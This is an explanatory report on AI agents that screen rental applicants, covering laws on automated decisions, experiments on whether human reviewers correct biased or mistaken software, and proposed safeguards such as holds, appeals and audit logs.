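Since May 1, 2026, the Renters' Rights Act 2025 has barred landlords and letting agents in England from refusing applicants because they have children or receive benefits, or denying them information or a viewing for those reasons. The act allows a narrow defense for justified restrictions involving children, and landlords can still check whether an applicant can afford the rent. Local councils can impose penalties of up to £7,000. The ban applies whether a person or an AI agent turns the applicant away, but the act gives no general right to the reasons for a refusal.

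### Why the thresholds differ

California originally proposed a much wider law. A 2024 draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions and could have included spreadsheets, according to Kegler Brown's *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The business group CalChamber (2025) argued that the privacy agency had no authority to create such broad opt-out rights and should limit them to decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency not to overregulate AI, StateScoop reports. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025.

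CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, similarly asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI falls outside the act when a person keeps full authority over the decision. By that standard, Ruth's manager could avoid the act by giving an employee the power to reject the agent's recommendation, even if the employee never used that power. Authority alone is a poor test because it doesn't show what the person actually did.

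Crenshaw makes a better objection, that a trained reviewer may study a file independently and reach the same conclusion as the software, yet Colorado's presumption would treat the agreement as evidence that the software influenced the decision. This could discourage landlords from paying for real reviews. But the landlord can rebut the presumption by showing what the reviewer examined, and it's much easier for the landlord to keep that record than for an applicant to discover that nobody opened the file. Consumer groups including EPIC have urged the state to strengthen its rules.

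### When the employee reads the file

The threshold matters more if the employee opens Ruth's file, considers it and agrees with the agent.

| Law | Clicks without opening the file | Reads the file and agrees |
|---|---|---|
| California | Rights apply if the business is covered | Rights do not apply |
| Colorado | Rights apply | Landlord may avoid them by proving an independent review |
| Article 22, claim against the landlord | Rights apply | Rights probably do not apply |
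| Article 22, claim against a scoring company | Rights apply if the landlord drew strongly on the score | Same test, but harder to meet |
| EU AI Act, once in effect | Rights apply if the system is high-risk | Same |
| UK data protection law | Rights apply | Rights probably do not apply |

Ruth also keeps her federal credit-reporting rights in either case, provided that the manager relied on a consumer report.

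A rejected applicant usually can't tell how much a person was involved in the decision. The vendor's software may record whether an employee opened her file and for how long, but she sees only the refusal. In California, a manager who believes that staff are sufficiently involved won't send the notice telling her about the software. She would have to suspect automation and complain to the state, which could then ask for the logs.

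A real review can also fail to correct the mistake. The employee might overlook that Ruth is paid biweekly, as the agent did, and agree that she earns too little. Ruth would still lose the apartment, but the manager would no longer owe her an explanation or an appeal under California's regulations.

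## Whether human review changes the outcome

A right to human review helps Ruth little unless the reviewer is able and willing to overturn the refusal. In the most relevant experiment, landlords were almost as likely to reject applicants with no eviction order on record as applicants with one. In studies of hiring, lending and other fields, reviewers sometimes copy the software's bias, sometimes reduce it, and sometimes add their own.

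### When the review takes place

A person can review a refusal before it goes out, when the applicant appeals, or in a later audit of a sample of decisions. The table sketches how each review would probably work at a property manager that uses an AI agent.

| | Before the refusal | On appeal | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | The agent's summary, and the file if they open it | The file, plus the applicant's explanation and documents | Files and logs from many applicants |
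| Authority | Can stop the refusal | Can reverse it, if the home is still free | Can change the rules, but rarely the result |
| Time | Seconds or minutes per file | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |
| Cost of disagreeing | A slower queue, and blame if the tenant stops paying | Contradicting a colleague, and perhaps disappointing another applicant | Admitting that earlier refusals were wrong |

Disagreeing with the agent is riskier for an employee than agreeing. If they overrule a refusal and the tenant stops paying, the landlord can blame them, but nobody is likely to notice if they uphold a wrong refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for real oversight that address this. Reviewers should be able to override the software without hurting their careers, even if they have speed targets. They also need training that includes cases known to be wrong,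 and information about the software's confidence and limits when they decide.

Many landlords lack even basic information. A manager who receives only a score or a recommendation can delay a refusal but can't really review it.

### How landlords read screening reports

*Which Information Matters?* (So, 2022) tested how landlords decide when they have more information about applicants. The experiment recruited 209 self-described US landlords through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each judged 25 invented screening reports, spending at least a minute on each, for a total of 5,225 decisions. They could accept the applicant, accept with a deposit of up to three months' rent, or reject.

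Five of the 25 reports showed no criminal or eviction record. Ten showed a less serious record, such as an arrest, a misdemeanor, or an eviction case that was dismissed, settled or only filed. The other ten showed a more serious one, such as a felony conviction or an eviction order. Every applicant had a "fair" credit score, and the reports left out names so that landlords couldn't react to them.

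The landlords saw the records in one of three formats. The approval rates below are calculated from the odds that So reports and include acceptances with a deposit.

| What landlords saw | No record | Less serious record | More serious record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that a record existed | 92% | 74% | 73% |
| A risk score, with details behind a link | 95% | 62% | 39% |
| Details without a score | 95% | 72% | 60% |

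Landlords accepted applicants with less serious records at about the same rate whether or not they saw the details. They accepted 72 percent after seeing the details and 74 percent when they knew only that a record existed. For eviction records alone, landlords who saw the details accepted 74 percent of applicants without an eviction order and 68 percent of those with one. A dismissed case like Ruth's therefore counted against an applicant almost as much as an eviction.

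Landlords who saw a risk score distinguished more sharply between applicants who had an eviction order and those who had an eviction record but no order, but they approved fewer of both. They accepted 42 percent of applicants with an order and 65 percent of those with only a record. The latter figure was 74 percent without a score, but the sample is too small to be sure that the score caused the drop. Landlords who saw scores also asked for larger deposits when they conditionally accepted applicants with records. For a $1,400 apartment, So's estimates imply a deposit roughly $300 to $360 higher than when landlords knew only that a record existed.

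According to So, the effect of the scores is automation bias, the tendency to follow software even when other information points the other way. That reading is reasonable, but the scores in the experiment were sensible summaries of the records, and landlords had to click to see the details. The results show that scores influence landlords, but they don't show that landlords would follow a plainly wrong score.

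The landlords' explanations suggest that many had decided before reading the file. Of those whose answers So analyzed, 49 percent applied a blanket policy to eviction records, while 60 percent weighed the details of criminal records. One wrote that for evictions "it doesn't matter how long ago or how the case was disposed". A second reviewer with that policy would refuse Ruth again, however carefully they read her file.

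The experiment involved no real tenants or money, and it had no way to verify that the participants were landlords. About 87 percent said they managed fewer than ten units, so the results are more relevant to an owner like Ruth's than to a large company.

### What landlords say they do

Forty percent of the California landlords charging the lowest rents told TechEquity that they simply followed the screening company's score or recommendation, compared with 37 percent of all California landlords surveyed. TechEquity also cites a National Consumer Law Center survey in which 54 percent of respondents said private landlords rarely consider extenuating circumstances and 24 percent said they never do. The respondents were lawyers, advocates and housing counselors, who mostly meet renters after something has gone wrong, so they probably see the worst cases.

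Landlords describe themselves as more careful. In a survey by RentRedi, which sells software to landlords, more than 60 percent said they verified an applicant's employment, income, references, credit score and rental history before deciding (*Background Checks Are Top Priority for Landlords*). But a landlord who verifies the facts can still apply a blanket policy, for example by confirming that Ruth's eviction case is genuine and then rejecting her for it.

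More personal attention also has risks. Mann Publications' *Agents of Tech* reports that 61 percent of the nearly 700 landlords in the RentRedi survey looked at applicants' social media. An applicant's profile can reveal a protected characteristic, such as religion or disability.

### Hiring: reviewers who copy the software

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how racially biased AI recommendations affect human decisions in hiring. The 528 participants completed a total of 1,526 résumé-screening tasks, with four minutes per task to choose three of five candidates for interview. They chose white and non-white candidates equally often when they had no AI recommendations or unbiased ones. When the simulated AI favored one group, they favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time.

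The recommendations sometimes influenced even participants who thought they were poor or unimportant. When participants first took a test of unconscious racial associations, they selected candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes 13 percent more often, so preparation can help somewhat.

The 90 percent figure probably overstates how often a careful reviewer would accept an obvious mistake. Wilson and colleagues chose candidates with similar qualifications, so participants had little reason to disagree with the AI. In Ruth's case, the reviewer could compare $3,300 with her payslips and see that the agent was wrong. But reviewers often face close calls, and the experiment suggests that the AI's recommendation can easily determine the outcome in those cases.

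### Hiring and lending: reviewers who follow their own preferences

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's research service. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group had no AI advice, a second had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favored men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

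Without AI, the professionals somewhat favored women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the biased one turned it into a preference for men. The professionals were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, so the warning didn't make them noticeably more cautious.

Participants didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Their own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. Most would have earned more by following the AI completely. Biased advice therefore still did harm, and reviewers failed to benefit from good advice. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

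The researchers conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination. Oversight may still have reduced it, since participants followed the biased AI's recommendations so loosely that their own choices were probably less skewed. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving reviewers clear guidance on when to override the software and data on their own performance. A property manager's employee who lacks that data could refuse good applicants for years without realizing it.

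### Hiring: a case where people helped

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters' real work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and Kaya's employer. The recruiters look for people to contact about a vacancy, and they can check a list of candidates recommended by software before they search the database. The study covered 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and divided women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means equal treatment.

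The ratio would have been 0.70 if Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top candidates. It was 0.79 among candidates whom recruiters picked from the software's list, so human selection improved on the list. It was 0.81 when recruiters ignored the list and 0.85 when they checked it and then searched for more people, so people and software together did better than either alone.

Recruiters at Jobindex decided when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed to fill, so vacancies weren't randomly assigned to the two methods. The software's recommendations were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list, and some of the gain may come from that difference.

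The recruiters' task also differed from one-click approval. They couldn't see names, photos or genders in the search results, looked at about 106 résumés per vacancy, and could add anyone the software had missed. The closest equivalent in letting would be a manager who can see every application, not just the three an AI agent forwards.

### Housing services, courts and admissions

Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, examined a scoring tool that helps homelessness services staff decide who receives scarce housing assistance. After the tool was introduced, staff decisions matched its scores more closely, and the scores were distributed similarly across racial groups. Yet the researchers found no evidence of a corresponding fall in racial disparities in who received help.

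Evidence from courts suggests that when people override software recommendations, some of their changes are biased and others are improvements. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. It also covers work suggesting that racial bias explains some overrides, and a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. A tool's effects can also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a tool and then drifted back to their earlier practice.

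Reviewers can sometimes resist arbitrary scores. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions that randomly varied which of two models supplied an applicant's score. It found no sign that this swayed the admissions readers. Every application still got a human review, which may be why the score mattered so little.

A common compromise is to send only uncertain cases to a person. HIIG, a German internet research institute, argues from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a legal analysis that also uses lending as an example, warns that when the software leans toward approval but flags the case as uncertain, a prejudiced lender gets a chance to refuse. For rentals, this suggests letting reviewers overturn an agent's refusals but not its approvals. Landlords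 would object that software also approves forged applications, so the rule would need an exception for documented fraud.

### How many wrong refusals review can fix

In a hypothetical example, an agent refuses 1,000 rental applications, 50 of them wrongly. A person reviews a random 20 percent of the refusals, which includes about 10 of the errors, and corrects 40 percent of the errors they see. That fixes about 4 wrong refusals and leaves about 46.

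If *c* is the share of refusals reviewed and *d* is the share of errors in those refusals that the reviewer corrects, the reviewer corrects 50 × *c* × *d* errors.

| Refusals reviewed | Errors corrected when seen | Wrong refusals fixed | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 4 | 46 |
| 20% | 80% | 8 | 42 |
| 100% | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | 80% | 40 | 10 |

In the last two cases, a company could truthfully say that a person reviews every refusal, even though one process fixes twice as many errors as the other.

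If a review takes six minutes and staff cost $30 an hour, reviewing all 1,000 refusals costs $3,000, or $150 for each of the 20 errors fixed. If reviewers need twelve minutes per file to catch 80 percent of errors, the total is $6,000 for 40 errors, also $150 each. The applicants would have paid about $50,000 in fees at $50 each, so the cost of staff time is a weak argument against review.

Landlords' better argument is that reviewers make mistakes too. If reviewers wrongly overturn 2 percent of the 950 correct refusals, the landlord gets 19 tenants who should have been refused. If that led to two extra evictions, at $5,600 to $7,000 each for a $1,400 apartment, the landlord would lose $11,200 to $14,000, much more than the cost of the reviewers' time. Landlords therefore have good reason to want reviewers who are accurate, not just lenient.

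Appeals can also come too late, because the home may be rented to someone else before the refusal is corrected. Suppose nobody checks refusals in advance, 10 of the 50 wrongly refused applicants appeal, and the reviewer corrects 8 of those refusals. If the home is still free in a quarter of the corrected cases, only 2 people get it. The reviewer would have corrected 80 percent of the wrongful refusals that were appealed, but 48 of the 50 applicants would still not get the home they applied for.

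An audit doesn't get homes for any of the 50 wrongly refused applicants, but even a fairly weak one can prevent later errors that have the same cause. Suppose 25 of the wrong refusals happened because the agent misread biweekly pay. An auditor who checks a random 20 percent of refusals and recognizes 40 percent of the errors in that sample has an 8 percent chance of catching any particular error. The chance of catching at least one of the 25 is 1 − 0.92²⁵, or about 88 percent. If the auditor works out the cause and the vendor fixes it, the next 1,000 refusals could contain 25 fewer errors.

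### Designs that could make review count

None of these experiments tested the designs below on rental applications, so the case for them rests mainly on how they should work and what they would cost. The costs in the table are estimates for a $1,400 apartment.

| Design | Cost to the landlord | Cost to the next applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance to explain before refusal | Messages, and perhaps a day's delay | The same delay |
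| No refusal without a person | $3 to $6 per refusal in the example | Minutes or hours |
| Fast approvals, slower refusals | Staff time on refusals only | None, and perhaps a faster approval |
| Two-day hold on the home | Up to $93 in lost rent | Two days' wait, and perhaps the home |
| Appeal to someone new | A second reviewer's time | None, unless the landlord holds the home |
| Log of records and steps | Storage, and evidence a plaintiff could use | None |
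| Published reversal rates | Record-keeping and possible embarrassment | None |

**A chance to explain** is probably the most useful measure for the effort it takes. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights recommends that landlords invite applicants to explain eviction filings, criminal records or gaps in employment during the application, because most people lack the time or resources to appeal afterwards. An agent could do this in one message: "We calculated your monthly income as $3,300, which is below the $3,500 requirement. Is this correct?" Ruth could then reply, while the home is still available, that she is paid every two weeks.

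This works best when the dispute is about facts. If the landlord rejects everyone with an eviction filing, explaining that the case was dismissed won't help. Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* argues that screening scores encourage such rigid rules, and asks the agency to act against companies that promote them. Landlords could also object that telling applicants which figure failed helps fraudsters forge better documents. CRE Daily's *AI Tenant Screening Worsens Housing Access, Discrimination* lists less fraud, fewer evictions and less paperwork as the main benefits claimed for these tools. A landlord can keep most of the protection against fraud by checking corrected figures with the employer or payroll company.

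Requiring a person to approve every refusal gives someone the chance to stop a mistake, but doesn't ensure that they will look for one. Dwelly's one-click approvals show how little the human step can involve. A better version would have the reviewer open the file and record a decision before seeing the agent's. The manager could also slip in some files with known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 8 of 20, a rough estimate is that they catch 40 percent of such errors.

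Letting the agent approve applications quickly but sending possible refusals to a human reviewer puts human effort where a mistake harms the applicant most. However, an applicant whose file waits overnight for review can lose the apartment to someone the agent approves in ten minutes. People with irregular pay or common names would wait most often. The landlord therefore needs to hold the home, or at least the applicant's place in line, during the review.

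### Holding the home

A short hold gives an applicant time to correct an error before someone else takes the home. In the dated example, Ruth received her refusal on Monday evening and someone else signed on Thursday. A hold until Wednesday evening would have given her two days to send the court's order, whereas a screening company normally has 30 days to resolve a dispute. She would have needed to know the reason for the refusal straight away, or she would have spent the hold waiting for her file.

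Holding the apartment after every refusal would be wasteful. If each of 1,000 refusals delayed a rental by two days, landlords would lose about $93,000 in rent. A hold could instead start only when the applicant promptly challenges a specific fact. If 100 people did so, including 35 of the 50 wrongly refused, and reviewers corrected 80 percent of those 35 errors, 28 people would get another chance for at most $9,300, or about $330 each. The cost would often be lower, because landlords advertise many homes before the previous tenant has left.

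While the apartment is on hold, the next applicant may have to turn down another one, and they may lose this one if the challenge succeeds. The hold is easiest to justify when the landlord takes the first qualified applicant, because Ruth was ahead in line and should have passed. If the landlord compares several applicants, she is entitled to a fair comparison but might still not be chosen. Upturn notes that application fees are typically non-refundable, so a landlord should tell new applicants about the hold before charging them.

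Colorado's August draft rules would require something similar "where possible", but small landlords could find even two days difficult. A sensible rule might let the landlord end the hold as soon as someone has reviewed the applicant's evidence, which could take an hour.

### Appeals, logs and published results

An appeal should go to someone who didn't approve the refusal, since people are often reluctant to reverse themselves. TechEquity recommends that landlords create specific procedures for appealing a software-based assessment. The new reviewer also needs the power to override the software's result, which Mary Louis's management company said it didn't have. Ruth's manager may have no colleague to ask, but the owner could hear the appeal. The owner may be just as attached to the rule about evictions, so a new reviewer is more likely to correct a mistake than to change a policy.

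A log makes reviews and appeals easier. It should record the documents the agent received, the figures it extracted, its messages, the version of the model and instructions, and what the reviewer opened before deciding. An appeal reviewer could then see within minutes, for example, that the agent had added up two payslips and ignored the other 24. The log will sometimes help someone sue the landlord, but a landlord who reviewed the file properly can also use it to prove that they did. Because the log contains sensitive information, the landlord should limit who can read it and how long to keep it.

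Published reversal rates could help renters and regulators spot reviewers who approve everything, but they are easy to misread. In the worked example, the reviewer reversed 4 of 200 refusals, or 2 percent, and missed 6 errors. A reviewer who found every error in 200 refusals that contained only 4 would have the same rate. A company could also lower its rate by making appeals difficult. The rates would be much more informative if the company also published how many people appealed, how long decisions took, how many applicants got the home, and how often reviewers caught the planted errors.

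Even a careful audit may not show whether a reviewer was right, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have paid the rent. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that it is hard to show that software unduly influenced someone when there is no agreed correct outcome. An auditor can still check whether the income figure was correct, whether the eviction record belonged to the applicant, and whether the landlord applied the same rule to everyone.

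### Letting software earn authority

Dwelly's rule that "autonomy is earned" could be a useful safeguard if landlords applied it separately to each task. An agent might first have to be shown to read payslips correctly, then to compare income with the rent, and only then be allowed to send refusals based on that comparison. During testing, people would make the same decisions without seeing the agent's answers, and someone else would review the disagreements.

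The number of tests needed depends on how much error the landlord will tolerate. If an agent is wrong 1 percent of the time, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 random files in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰). Getting all 300 right is therefore fairly good evidence that its error rate is below 1 percent. But it is weak evidence about unusual files, which might make up only a few of the 300, so the vendor should run separate tests on files from applicants with biweekly pay, several jobs or common names.

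An owner with three units could never collect that many applications. The vendor would have to run the tests across its customers, publish the results, and repeat the tests whenever it changed the model. In the meantime, a person would still need to review any file of a kind that tests hadn't shown the agent could read. Refusals based on a prediction of who will pay rent should probably stay with people much longer, because the landlord can't check them by looking at a payslip.
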